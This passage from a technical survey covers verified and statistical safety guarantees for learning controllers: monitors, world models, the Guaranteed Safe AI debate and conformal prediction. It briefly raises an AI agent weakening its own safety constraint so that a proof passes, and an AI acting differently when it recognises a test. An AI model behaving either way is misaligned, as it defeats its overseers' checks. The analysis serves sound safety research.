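This short argument covers every speed, every gap that satisfies the starting condition, and every positive A, B and T. Each proof for the racing car covered only one policy and a narrow range of starting positions. However, this approach requires simple physics, and someone has to find the invariant.

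The proof also provides no basis for choosing among the actions it permits, and in most states it permits several. Fulton and Platzer use reinforcement learning to choose well among them.

### Turning the proof into monitors

KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for this logic, checks such proofs by computer. Its ModelPlex algorithm then converts the formula into two tests that are simple enough to run while driving:

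- The controller monitor takes the current state and a proposed action, and accepts the action if the controller in the proof could have chosen it. In the example, it always accepts braking and accepts accelerating only if C is true.
- The model monitor takes the previous state, the action and the new state, and accepts them only if the model's equations allow that change. After t seconds of braking, for example, the speed must have fallen by exactly Bt.

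ModelPlex also produces a proof that the monitors are correct. The learning loop uses them as follows:

1. Test the most recent change of state with the model monitor.
2. If it passes, choose among the actions that the controller monitor accepts.
3. If it fails, choose among all actions.
4. Act, observe the new state and the reward, and update what the learner knows.

Fulton and Platzer proved that if the model is accurate, every state the system reaches is safe. The result holds for any learning algorithm and from the start of training, whereas verifying a finished policy does not prevent crashes during training. They assume that the learner observes the full state directly, so the proof would not cover a laser sensor that misses a wall.

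The "speculative" in the name refers to step 3, which removes the restrictions when something has gone wrong. The restrictions come from the model, so if the model is wrong, an action it forbids may be the one that prevents a crash. In that situation the proof can't be used to choose a safe action, and the learner has to rely on what it has learned.

### Weak brakes on a wet road

Suppose the engineers assumed B = 8, but rain has halved the real value to 4. The car approaches the obstacle at 20 meters per second, and at a gap of just over 27.5 meters the controller monitor lets it accelerate once more. Then it brakes as hard as it can:

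| Moment | Predicted speed | Actual speed | Gap left | Gap needed to stop in the rain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starts to accelerate | 20.0 m/s | 20.0 m/s | 27.5 m | 50.0 m |
| 0.1 s later, starts to brake | 20.2 m/s | 20.2 m/s | 25.5 m | 51.0 m |
| 0.2 s later, first mismatch | 19.4 m/s | 19.8 m/s | 23.5 m | 49.0 m |

The model monitor detects the weak braking after a single interval, because the speed has fallen by 0.4 meters per second instead of 0.8. But by then the car needs more than twice the distance it has left to stop. Even if it keeps braking, it hits the obstacle at about 14 meters per second, or 32 miles per hour.

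The monitor couldn't have raised the alarm earlier, because the car moves the same way on both roads until it brakes. A monitor can only test the parts of a model that the system has used, and here the most important part, braking, comes last.

Sensor noise would delay the alarm further. If each speed reading can be off by 0.5 meters per second, the measured change in speed can be off by 1 meter per second. The monitor has to allow for that error, so it may need half a second of braking to distinguish the two roads, during which the car travels almost 10 meters.

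Testing the brakes briefly and early enough would solve the problem. At a gap of 60 meters, braking for a tenth of a second reveals that the road is wet and leaves 58 meters, and the car needs 48 to stop. Justified Speculative Control does not plan such tests.

### Cruise control in simulation

Fulton and Platzer's experiments used a follower car and a leader car on a straight line. The follower could brake, accelerate or keep its speed relative to the leader. The learner used Q-learning, which keeps a table with an estimate of the future reward for each action in each state. After training, the researchers ran the learned policy from every starting state in which braking could still prevent a crash, 12,848 in all:

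| Training steps | Method | Crashed | Fell too far behind | Followed steadily |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | With monitors | 0 | 12,559 | 289 |
| 1,000 | Ordinary Q-learning | 10,644 | 2,162 | 42 |
| 100,000 | With monitors | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| 100,000 | Ordinary Q-learning | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |

The monitored learner never crashed, as the theorem guarantees when the model is accurate. However, even after the longest training, it fell too far behind the lead car from 96% of the starting states. The proof permits this, since a car that always drops back never hits the one ahead. According to the paper's text, the monitored learner fell behind less often than the ordinary learner, but the table shows the opposite.

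The monitored learner also followed steadily from more states, 473 compared with 72. Fulton and Platzer conclude that the monitors make learning more efficient. They may be right, but the comparison is a weak test because the ordinary learner would have been easy to beat. It crashed from over 80% of the starting states and hardly improved with a hundred times as much training.

In a second experiment, the simulator departed from the model by suddenly moving the cars two units closer together with 5% probability. Only 3 to 7 starting states led to crashes under the monitored policies, compared with more than 10,500 under the ordinary ones. This is encouraging, although a policy that usually drops far behind the car ahead is in little danger from a small jump.

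Another version of the method gives the learner a goal for when the model monitor fails. It penalizes the distance between the observed behavior and the model's predictions, so the learner tries to get back to conditions that the proof covers. With jumps at 5%, 25% and 50% probability, this version crashed from 2, 16 and 34 starting states, compared with 3, 18 and 41 for the original method. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

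Brief jumps are also a mild kind of model error, because the model is right again a moment later, whereas a fault like weak brakes persists. When the same researchers later tested a lasting error in the car's acceleration, Justified Speculative Control crashed 204 times in 1,000 training episodes.

### Keeping several models until the evidence rules them out

That later test comes from *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019), which replaces the single model with a set of candidates, each with its own proof and monitors. At every step, the system discards the candidates that contradict the latest observation, then takes only actions that are safe under all the remaining ones.

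With B = 8 and B = 4 as the candidates, the car must at first use the more cautious limit and stop accelerating at a gap of 53 meters, which keeps it safe whichever road it is on. The first tenth of a second of braking rules out one candidate. If the speed falls by 0.8 meters per second, the system discards B = 4 and may accelerate at gaps down to 27.5 meters. If the speed falls by 0.4, the system discards B = 8 and keeps the 53-meter limit.

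An active version of the method performs such experiments deliberately. At each step, with some probability, it chooses a safe action for which the candidates predict different results, such as braking early. Fulton and Platzer proved that the system never discards an accurate candidate. They also proved that the active version eventually eliminates every wrong candidate if each state offers a safe action that distinguishes that candidate from the accurate model. This condition is demanding because, for example, a car at rest cannot test its brakes.

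The candidates come from what the researchers call verification-preserving model updates. A model contains assumptions about the world, such as the equations of motion, and a controller that engineers derived from those assumptions. If only the equations change, the old proof no longer fits. An update therefore changes the equations, the controller and the proof together, and the theorem prover checks the new proof like any other. Fulton and Platzer describe five kinds:

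- Replace a symbol with a measured value. The braking proof holds for any positive B, so it still holds after someone substitutes 4.
- Replace a worst-case bound with a closer approximation, and prove that the approximation is still a valid bound.
- Add a noise term to the equations and widen the controller's safety margins to match.
- Let a stationary obstacle move, for example in a circle, and require the car to stay clear of the whole circle.
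- Search for linear equations that fit recorded data, then derive a controller and a proof from them.

The engineers usually do this before deployment, because constructing new proofs takes time. The safety constraint stays the same throughout. This makes the method much safer than one that only retrains on new data, because even if a bad fit to the data produces a wrong model, the controller still has a proof.

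In the cruise-control test, an unknown factor multiplied the follower's acceleration and changed between episodes. The new method had no crashes in 1,000 episodes and earned more reward than Justified Speculative Control. In a second test, a car passes through an intersection and then approaches a crosswalk, where a pedestrian may step into the road or continue along the sidewalk. The system returns to the full set of models when it switches tasks. Both tests were simulated, with simplified motion and monitors translated into Python by hand.

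### If no candidate is right

The safety theorem requires at least one candidate model to be accurate. Crashes disappeared in the cruise-control test partly because the system's candidates always included the true factor.

Suppose an oily road reduces B to 3. At 20 meters per second and a gap of 53 meters, both candidates allow the car to accelerate. It then needs 68 meters to stop but has only 51, so it hits the obstacle at about 10 meters per second. As with the single model, the first evidence of trouble comes when the car brakes.

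The speed falls by 0.3 meters per second in the first interval, which contradicts both candidate models, so the system discards them. The published algorithm allows any action that is safe under every remaining model. With no models left, every action passes this test, including full acceleration. The theorem excludes this case by assumption, but a real car would need a rule for it, such as braking hard and alerting the driver. No proof would support that rule, though it is clearly better than accelerating.

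Exact models can also fail when the car brakes better than the worst candidate assumes. If B is really 6, assuming B = 4 would keep the car safe, but the monitor discards that model because its predictions don't match the car's braking. A single model in which B can be anything from 4 to 8 would work better. The controller then always has to assume 4, and the monitor accepts any braking within the range. The car gives up some performance, but the model can be correct without an exact value for B.

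### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to apply this kind of reasoning to systems far more powerful than cruise control. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes that developers of sufficiently dangerous AI systems should have to provide quantitative safety guarantees, as builders of aircraft and nuclear plants do. Its seventeen authors include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Clark Barrett, who co-created Reluplex.

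A guarantee in their sense has three parts: a world model that describes how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification that describes which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification in the world model or bounds the probability that it doesn't. A claim about a policy, a model and a constraint has the same structure, but here the model may have to include people, institutions or the human body.

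Their main argument is that testing cannot provide enough confidence. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without an intervention, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles, but only while conditions stay the same. Other drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars as they get used to them. A capable AI system might also recognize when it is being tested and behave differently.

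The paper ranks possible world models by how much safety they would provide if they worked:

| Level | World model |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | None, with all assumptions hidden in the training data |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested against models that people have written |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they soundly summarize the laws of physics |
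| 5 | None, because the system meets the specification in every possible world |

Dalrymple and colleagues place hand-written models, such as those for aircraft controllers, at levels 4 and 5. A model's level doesn't guarantee that it is accurate. The equations in the braking example are hand-written and anyone can audit them in a minute, but with B = 8 they are wrong in the rain.

Their design for self-driving cars resembles Fulton and Platzer's. Runtime monitors check the world model's assumptions, and if these fail, a backup system takes over, whereas Justified Speculative Control hands control to the learner. The backup has to satisfy a smaller set of safety rules, with weaker assumptions about the surroundings.

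### Can anyone build an adequate world model?

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. He cites the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to rule out certain faults in the landing software, but they had no proof that the craft would land safely or that its computer would not short-circuit. Self-driving cars also have no proof that they will never crash.

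Dickson also argues that the most serious threats are too complex to model. He says that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, specially simplified cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even a good model would need sufficiently detailed measurements of the body's initial state.

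In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues that a proof about a world model only moves the difficulty, because the developer must still show that the model matches reality. He would rather researchers list the possible dangers and examine each one directly.

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated some of this and gave three replies:

1. A world model can include uncertainty about itself. If it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ.
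2. An AI system can only be a serious danger if it can make complicated plans that work reliably. If such plans are possible, then so are sufficiently accurate models of the world.
3. Every approach to safety depends on beliefs about the world that may be false. A world model at least states them openly.

The wet road illustrates why the third reply is persuasive. An engineer who sees B = 8 in the model can ask whether that value holds in rain, but an assumption implicit in training data is much harder to question.

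The first reply helps less than it seems to, because someone has to estimate ε, and an engineer who never thought of rain would have left it out of that estimate too. The second reply also has a gap, because a safety proof has to cover every way that things could go wrong, while a dangerous plan only has to succeed in one way. The AI system's knowledge of the world might also be in a form that people cannot audit.

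*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a later defense of the proposal, argues that a model does not need to predict a machine's exact temperature if it can correctly predict that the temperature will stay below 50 degrees. A model that includes everything that can happen, and perhaps more, is a sound over-approximation. The range from B = 4 to B = 8 is a small example, and it also removes most of the need to measure initial conditions exactly.

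For viruses, the post suggests checking whether any of the virus's proteins could help it enter a human cell by interacting with proteins on the cell's surface. If none could, the virus cannot infect anyone, and there is no need to simulate the whole body. This test would also reject some useful gene therapies.

The central disagreement is over how much a sound model rules out. To cover ice, the braking model needs B = 1, which would let the car accelerate only at gaps of 206 meters or more and make it useless in traffic. A commenter on the same post called it "risible" to think that over-approximations could be both sound and informative. Another comment asks how anyone could construct one for human psychology. The post concedes much of this. It recommends the approach for areas with well-understood science, such as power grids and supply chains, but does not consider it promising for chatbots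 or for problems that depend on what individual people do.

Dickson and Martinez Suñe also disagree about what the proposal promises. Dickson takes it to mean failure rates of zero, and says a claim about rough estimates would be much more reasonable. Martinez Suñe replied that the specification can itself allow some probability of harm. The definition in the 2024 paper supports Martinez Suñe's reading, but a bound on a probability still depends on the model being right.

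### Monitors and backup controllers

The same defense relies on monitors to catch the model's remaining errors. If observations differ from the model's predictions, the system switches to a more conservative mode. The commenter who found the over-approximations laughable liked monitoring but considered it "entirely pointless" for anyone who believed they had a guarantee. That goes too far, because the guarantee holds only if the model's predictions are correct, and the monitor checks them.

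The post also describes the "black-box simplex" architecture, which can protect a system that runs indefinitely without a proof that its advanced controller is safe for all time. The verifier only has to show that, for the next two steps or so, the system stays in states from which a simpler backup controller could recover. If the verifier cannot show this, the backup takes over.

The braking example already has this form. The backup controller brakes at full strength, and the recoverable states are those with g ≥ v²/2B. If the model overestimates how hard the car can brake, as on the wet road, it also overestimates the set of recoverable states, and the backup takes over too late. Engineers should therefore put most of their effort into modeling the backup and testing it regularly under real conditions. This is a much smaller task than modeling everything the advanced controller might encounter,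 which is an advantage of the design. The two research aircraft discussed later rely on a fixed protective layer for a similar reason.

### A change of direction in Britain

The largest attempt to put the proposal into practice is *Safeguarded AI*, a £59 million program at the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple was the program's first director. The original plan, from early 2024, was to demonstrate AI with mathematical guarantees in safety-critical industries. The organizers hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act on the world only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs.

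In November 2025, ARIA stopped the part of the program that would have trained specialized AI systems for this work. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general AI models were improving faster than he expected and would probably acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. The £18 million set aside for training went to software tools for writing and checking formal models and proofs.

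The program's revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026), adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The program, which ends in late 2027, now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. The plan still includes runtime monitoring and physical systems that combine a main controller, a monitor and a backup.

Neither document gives the world-model objection as a reason for the change, but the new starting point largely avoids it. A program's behavior follows from its code more directly than a road's behavior follows from any equation, and Dickson accepts that verification works for software. A good precedent is an earlier American program in which attackers spent a long time trying to break into systems containing formally verified software, including a helicopter that can carry a crew, and the verified components held up. Progress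 in AI also weakens Dickson's argument that AI would come too late to help with proofs, but it helps less with determining whether a model is true.

### World models that agents revise themselves

In Fulton and Platzer's approach, engineers prepare the candidate models in advance, so it doesn't cover cases where reality matches none of them. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, February 2026) proposes that agents should build and revise the models themselves. The paper is a research agenda and reports no experiments.

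Its running example is a robot that delivers packages in a warehouse and must not collide with workers or other machines. The robot learns a simplified model of the warehouse along with its policy, and a verifier checks the policy against the model throughout training. The robot also keeps estimating how much the model differs from the real warehouse in each area. If traffic patterns change and the safety margin shrinks, the verifier can reject a risky change to the policy or send the robot to collect more data.

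These estimates have to be local. Suppose the robot has trained mostly in the main corridor and then finds a shortcut it has rarely used. Its model predicts the shortcut is safe, but only because the robot has never encountered forklifts there. A single accuracy figure for the whole warehouse would hide this problem, so the verifier should mark the shortcut as uncertified until the robot has better data. Delgrange notes that current methods for estimating such errors are overly cautious and often assume the data come from a fixed distribution, which stops being true once the policy changes.

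One existing technique, safe policy improvement, keeps a set of models consistent with the data and accepts a new policy only if it is better than the old one under all of them. This resembles acting safely under every remaining candidate model, but the guarantee is weaker because a policy can improve on an unsafe predecessor and still be unsafe.

For situations that no existing model covers, Delgrange suggests using a large language model. If a corridor is blocked, the language model writes a new description of the warehouse as a small program, and a model checker such as Storm tests it against the specification. If the program fails, the language model revises it and tries again. The robot then plans with the new program, collects data and repeats the process.

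The model checker can prove that a policy is safe only in the warehouse the program describes. If the program leaves out the forklifts, only observation can reveal the omission, and that evidence may arrive late, as on the wet road. Delgrange lists other difficulties, including inconsistent programs, slow verification and errors that grow as the model and the specification drift.

Drift in the specification is the more worrying of the two, because the language model may revise the specification as well as the world model. In the blocked-corridor example, it has to change the task because the old route no longer exists. But if it can also rewrite its safety constraint, it can make a failed proof succeed by weakening that constraint. Fulton and Platzer's updates prevent this because they change the model, the controller and the proof but always keep the original constraint. An agent that writes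 its own world models could follow the same rule if people kept control of the constraint and let the agent revise only the task part of the specification.

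## Statistical guarantees when the dynamics are unknown

A braking proof needs equations of motion and a shield needs a list of states and transitions, but for many robots neither is available. Engineers can still run the policy many times and draw statistical conclusions from the results. The simplest method is to count failures. A more elaborate one, Conformal Safety Analysis, learns a model from recorded runs, measures its prediction errors, and allows for errors of that size. Both methods depend on future runs resembling the recorded ones, which they may not do after the policy is retrained.

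### How many runs without a failure?

If a policy fails in 1% of its runs, the chance that 300 independent runs all succeed is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. An engineer who sees 300 runs without a failure can therefore conclude, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 1%. The calculation uses no facts about the robot or its policy, so it works for any system. Rarer failures need proportionally more runs:

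| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs needed (95% confidence) | Test time at one minute per run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 299 | 5 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 2 days |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 3 weeks |
| 0.0001% | about 3 million | 5.7 years |

(The earlier table for shields gave 368 trials for 1% because it used two-sided intervals.)

A failure increases the number of runs needed to rule out a 1% failure rate, from 299 with no failures to 473 with one. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) expresses the same arithmetic as a probability distribution. After k failures in N runs, the chance that a new run is safe follows Beta(N − k, k + 1). After 300 runs with no failures, this distribution gives a 95% probability that the chance is above 99%.

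The statistical guarantee holds only if the policy stays fixed during the test and engineers don't keep retraining until one version passes. Suppose they test 20 versions with 300 runs each, and every version fails 1% of the time. Each has a 4.9% chance of passing by luck, so the chance that at least one passes is 63%.

### An error bound from 99 runs

Conformal prediction bounds the size of an error instead of the frequency of failures. Suppose a model predicts a robot's path, and engineers record the largest prediction error in each of 99 calibration runs. They take the 95th smallest of these errors as the bound. The largest error in a new run will then be within the bound with probability at least 95%.

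The proof uses only the ranks of the errors. If all 100 runs, the new one and the other 99, are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, then the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. Independent runs of the same policy in the same environment are exchangeable if their starting states are drawn in the same way. The new error exceeds the bound only if it is among the five largest, which has a probability of 5%. This holds however inaccurate the model is, since a bad model only makes the bound wider.

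The 95% is a probability over the whole procedure, including the draw of the 99 calibration runs. Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak (2026) point out in *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* that coverage, the share of new runs whose error is within the bound, would differ each time the calibration was repeated, and only its average would reach the target. With 99 runs, coverage follows a Beta(95, 5) distribution, so about 44% of calibration sets give coverage below 95%, and one in twenty gives less than about 91%.

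An engineer usually has only one calibration set, so a stronger guarantee is more useful. Using the 98th smallest error as the bound, instead of the 95th, gives 96% confidence that at least 95% of new runs will fall within it. The 96% is the probability that a randomly drawn calibration set produces a bound with this coverage.

Dietrich and colleagues also warn that engineers must choose the error rate before they look at the data. If they count the violations first and then set the rate to match, the standard guarantee no longer applies. A correction exists but gives a weaker result than counting failures on the same runs.

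### Conformal Safety Analysis

Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, combine conformal prediction with reachability, which earlier sections applied to known equations. Their Conformal Safety Analysis checks a fixed policy in four steps:

1. Train a neural network on recorded runs to predict the next state from the current state and action.
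2. Run the policy 1,000 times. For each run, let the network predict the whole path from the starting state alone, compare it with the real path, and compute an error bound for every time step.
3. Draw 2,000 new starting states. From each one, predict the path and widen it at every step by the error bound. A starting state passes if the widened path never touches an unsafe state.
4. Convert the share of starting states that pass into a lower bound on the probability that a new run is safe.

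Because step 2 measures the error of a 20-step prediction directly, the analysis doesn't have to work out how errors accumulate over 20 steps.

The bound has to hold at every step of a run, and Ma and colleagues allow a 10% chance that it fails at one or more steps. One option is to divide the 10% equally among the steps. For 50 steps, each gets 0.2%, and the bound for each step is the second-largest of its 1,000 errors. Beyond 100 steps, even the largest error is not enough to guarantee the required level, and the engineers would need more runs. The other option is to score each run by its largest weighted error over all steps and compute a single bound from the scores. In the experiments, the two options usually gave similar results.

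If V of N starting states pass, the final guarantee is

P(safe for K steps) ≥ (V/N − √(ln(2/δ)/2N)) × (1 − α) × (1 − δ).

Here α = 0.1 allows for prediction errors, and δ = 0.05 allows for an unlucky draw of starting states. The square root is 0.03 for N = 2,000, so even if every starting state passes, the guarantee is at most 0.97 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 83%.

The theorem behind this formula assumes that the error bound holds with 90% probability from each starting state. Ordinary conformal prediction provides 90% only on average over starting states, so the bound could fail every time from a small group of them. Subtracting 10 percentage points instead of multiplying by 0.9 fixes this. If every starting state passes, the guarantee is still about 83%.

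More seriously, counting failures would often give a stronger result. The calibration runs have to be as long as the horizon, so engineers can also check whether any of them violated the constraint. If none of the 1,000 did, the failure rate is below 0.3% with 95% confidence. Multiplying by 0.95 in the same way gives a guarantee of about 95%, without a model. The analysis adds information about individual starting states and about how close the policy comes to danger, which a training algorithm can use.

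### Seven simulated environments

Ma and colleagues use it for this purpose in ReCORS, their training method. It rewards the policy for performing the task, for keeping the widened paths safe, and for staying where the model predicts well. Training starts with a short horizon and gradually extends it. After each update, the method collects new runs with the current policy and refines the model. They tested it in seven environments:

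| Environment | Safety constraint |
| --- | --- |
| CartPole | Keep the pole within 11 degrees of vertical and the cart within 2.4 meters of the center |
| Lane following | Stay within 0.7 meters of the lane's center and 45 degrees of its direction |
| 2D drone | Stay in bounds, tilt at most 60 degrees and avoid obstacles |
| 3D drone | Stay in bounds, tilt at most 72 degrees and avoid obstacles |
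| 2D drone, moving obstacles | Stay at least 0.5 meters from the nearest obstacle |
| CarGoal | Avoid hazard zones and fragile objects |
| HalfCheetah | Keep a running robot within its velocity limit |

The baselines were five safe-learning algorithms: PPO-Lagrangian, PCPO, CRPO, P3O and RESPO. In CartPole, none of them had a useful guarantee beyond 20 steps (1 second), while ReCORS had a high verified safety probability through at least 50 steps (2.5 seconds).

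RESPO and CRPO did about as well as ReCORS on verified safety in the 2D and 3D drone tasks, but only because their drones learned to stay almost still. PPO-Lagrangian and CRPO earned more reward in several environments but were much less safe. ReCORS was the only method that combined good reward with verified safety. In runs too long for the analysis to cover, its policies rarely violated the constraints, and never clearly more often than the best baseline.

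The comparison of verified safety somewhat favors ReCORS, because it was the only method that trained its policies to be predictable. A baseline policy that seldom fails may still get a poor guarantee because the model predicts its behavior badly. All seven environments are simulations in which the policy observes the state perfectly, and Ma and colleagues name this as the main open problem.

### Certificates fitted to sampled runs

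Engineers use scenario optimization to fit something to data, such as the boundary of a safe region. They choose the best solution that satisfies the constraints in N sampled runs, and a theorem puts an upper bound on how often a new run will violate those constraints. The theorem covers convex problems, in which any local optimum is also the best overall.

The number of runs depends on how many parameters the engineers can adjust. With d parameters and no discarded runs, the violation rate is at most ε with confidence 1 − δ if

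Σ (N choose i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ δ, summing over i from 0 to d − 1.

With one parameter, this reduces to (1 − ε)ᴺ ≤ δ, the formula for failure-free testing. With ten parameters, ruling out a 1% violation rate takes about 1,570 runs instead of 299, because a flexible solution can fit the sample without fitting future runs.

*Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization* (O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos, 2025) showed that the two methods are closely related. Choosing the 95th smallest of 99 errors as a bound is a scenario problem in which the bound is the only parameter and the engineer discards the four largest errors.

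In *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, Prashant and Easwaran (2026) use scenario optimization to fit approximate safety certificates for policies that act on camera images. A neural network first compresses each image into a few numbers. From 1,000 sampled runs, they fit a cautious safe region and a generous one, which give a lower and an upper bound on the violation probability with 99.9% confidence. They then train the policy further on runs that lead into the area between the two regions.

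| Environment | After initial training | After targeted training | After ordinary further training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CartPole | 21–48% | 10–15% | 21–43% |
| Ant, a four-legged robot | 11–41% | 9–18% | 20–45% |

The targeted training clearly helped, but a policy that may violate its constraints in 15% of runs is far from safe. The initial bounds are also loose as estimates of the overall violation rate. Counting the unsafe runs among 1,000 would place the rate within a range of about 10 percentage points at the same confidence. The certificates are more useful for identifying where the policy is likely to fail.

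Prashant and Easwaran assume that the sampled runs are representative of runs in deployment under the same policy. They call this assumption trivial, but it is the one most likely to fail in a system that keeps learning.

### Models with uncertain weights

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one value for each. Where the data are sparse, plausible weights give different predictions, and the spread of those predictions indicates how uncertain the model is. *Probabilistic reach-avoid for Bayesian neural networks* (Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues, 2024) computes a lower bound on the probability that a policy reaches a goal without entering an unsafe state when such a network models the dynamics.

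The method divides the states into cells and works backward from the goal. If the model moves every state in cell A to cell B with probability at least 0.9, and the bound for B is 0.95, then the bound for A is at least 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. The same calculation can be used to choose the actions with the highest bound. In a navigation task, choosing actions this way gave certified probabilities eight to nine times as high as those of policies from ordinary reinforcement learning. The method does not yet scale to the environments used in leading reinforcement-learning research.

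The guarantee assumes that the distribution over weights is right. This distribution usually can't be computed exactly, and Wicker and colleagues note that their results are valid only for the approximation used. A bad model can lead to a false guarantee here, whereas with conformal prediction it leads to wide bounds.

Their model also draws new weights at every time step, which can hide a lasting error. Suppose a car's braking rate is either 4 or 8 m/s², with equal probability, and the car starts braking at 20 m/s, 40 meters from an obstacle. Real brakes stay weak or strong for the whole stop, so the car crashes half the time. If the model redraws the rate every tenth of a second, the rate averages close to 6 m/s², and the simulated car almost always stops in time.

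### A new policy makes old runs unrepresentative

Engineers often calibrate one policy and then use the error bound to design a better one. In *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026) use a small example to show how badly this can go. A quantity x starts between 0 and 1 and must not fall below 0. In the model, a positive control input raises x, but in reality it lowers x.

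The calibration policy always uses an input of −0.3. In the real system this raises x, so every run is safe. The model's errors are large, and conformal prediction gives a correct 90% bound on them of about 1.34. The engineers then build a new controller that keeps the model's x far enough above 0 to allow for errors of up to 1.34. This requires a strong positive input, which in the real system pushes x below 0 in less than a second from every starting point. The largest error in each run is now at least 2.5, so the bound that was correct for the calibration policy does not hold for the new controller.

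People also react to a changed policy. In *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025), a simulated pedestrian moves away from a car, but the predicted path ignores this reaction. With bounds from earlier runs, the predicted region contained nearly 0% of the pedestrian's actual paths, against a target of 90%.

Losing the guarantee does not always lead to harm. In the 2026 study, a simulated robot crossed a maze of 17 obstacles. A bound calibrated once covered the model error in only 66.8% of later runs, against a target of 90%, but the robot never hit anything. Engineers could not have known from the calibration that the robot would avoid collisions.

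### Recalibrating after every update

Engineers can try to correct for this by collecting new calibration runs after each change to the policy, but this takes many runs. The pedestrian study used 1,000 per update and the maze experiment used 200. The new data also come too late for the first runs of the new policy, which engineers have to carry out before they have data on it. In the maze, recalibrating each time without any further correction gave 87.2% coverage, still below the target.

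Both studies therefore add a margin for the effect of the update itself. Let r be the current safety distance and q the bound from the latest runs, and suppose that changing the safety distance by one meter changes the prediction error by at most κ meters. The next safety distance r′ must then satisfy

r′ ≥ q + κ |r′ − r|.

In a test with six simulated drones, the initial distance was 8 meters and κ was 0.6. The first 200 runs gave q = 1.31 meters. The smallest distance that satisfies the rule is (1.31 + 0.6 × 8)/1.6 = 3.82 meters, so the distance could not be reduced to 1.31 meters in one update. After five updates, it had fallen to about 1.02 meters. In the maze, the same kind of rule raised the coverage to 99.8%.

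κ is hard to find. Its theoretical value grows exponentially with the length of the run and depends on how sharply the real system responds to small changes, which is hard to know when the dynamics are unknown. Engineers can estimate κ from data, but the guarantee then holds with somewhat lower confidence. The guarantee is wrong if κ is too small, and the simple formula no longer works if κ is 1 or more. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies a similar correction to groups of agents, where updating the safety margins can change how all of them behave.

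*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) instead limits how much the policy can change. The method starts with a policy known to be safe and caps how much more likely the new policy can make any action. If the safe policy violates a constraint in 0.1% of its decisions, and no action becomes more than ten times as likely, the new policy's violation rate is at most 1%. To find how high the cap can be, the method reweights the old data by the ratio of the two policies' action probabilities. It needs no new runs before the update because these probabilities are known exactly.

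They tested this on medical question answering, active learning and the design of biological molecules. In the molecule design task, a moderate limit on risk even improved performance by avoiding wasted attempts. Long control tasks would be harder because the ratios multiply from step to step. If the action at each of 50 steps is 1.1 times as likely, the whole sequence is 117 times as likely. The method also cannot allow actions that the safe policy never takes, and it assumes the environment stays the same.

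### When the environment changes

Three hundred clean runs on a dry road provide no evidence about a wet road. Robust conformal prediction allows for a limited change in the environment by using a larger bound. Suppose the error distribution may shift by up to 3 percentage points in total variation distance, the measure introduced with the shields. Taking the 98th smallest of 99 errors instead of the 95th preserves the 95% guarantee. If the shift could be 5 points, no number of calibration runs would preserve the guarantee, because the new environment might produce arbitrarily large errors in 5% of runs.

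Someone also has to know how large the shift can be. Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, try to keep it small by using an observable condition, such as traffic density. They train a generative model to produce artificial movements of other road users for each density. When the density changes, the system recalibrates on artificial data for the new density, with a margin for the generative model's errors. In a simulator, this led to fewer safety violations than calibration on a fixed dataset. The method cannot help with changes that the observed condition does not reflect, such as drivers becoming more aggressive at the same traffic density.

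Adaptive conformal prediction avoids assumptions about the shift by widening the bound after each miss and narrowing it after each success. However, Rahaman and colleagues point out that it guarantees coverage only on average over time. A car whose predictions are right on 90% of its drives could meet that guarantee even if every miss came in the rain.

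## Two aircraft whose control software kept changing

When a policy changes, a proof about its old weights no longer applies, and a statistical guarantee usually needs new runs. Two research aircraft flew with software that kept changing. A neural network on NASA's F-15 adjusted its own weights in the air, and engineers replaced learned agents on the US Air Force's X-62A between flights, sometimes within hours. Neither program published a proof that each new version was safe, and both relied on a fixed layer of limits around the software, with a human pilot on board.

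### A network that learned in flight

NASA wanted a control system that could cope with sudden damage. Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* gives the example of an airplane lost in 1984. Its wings had changed angle without the matching transfer of fuel, which made it too unstable for its control system to handle.

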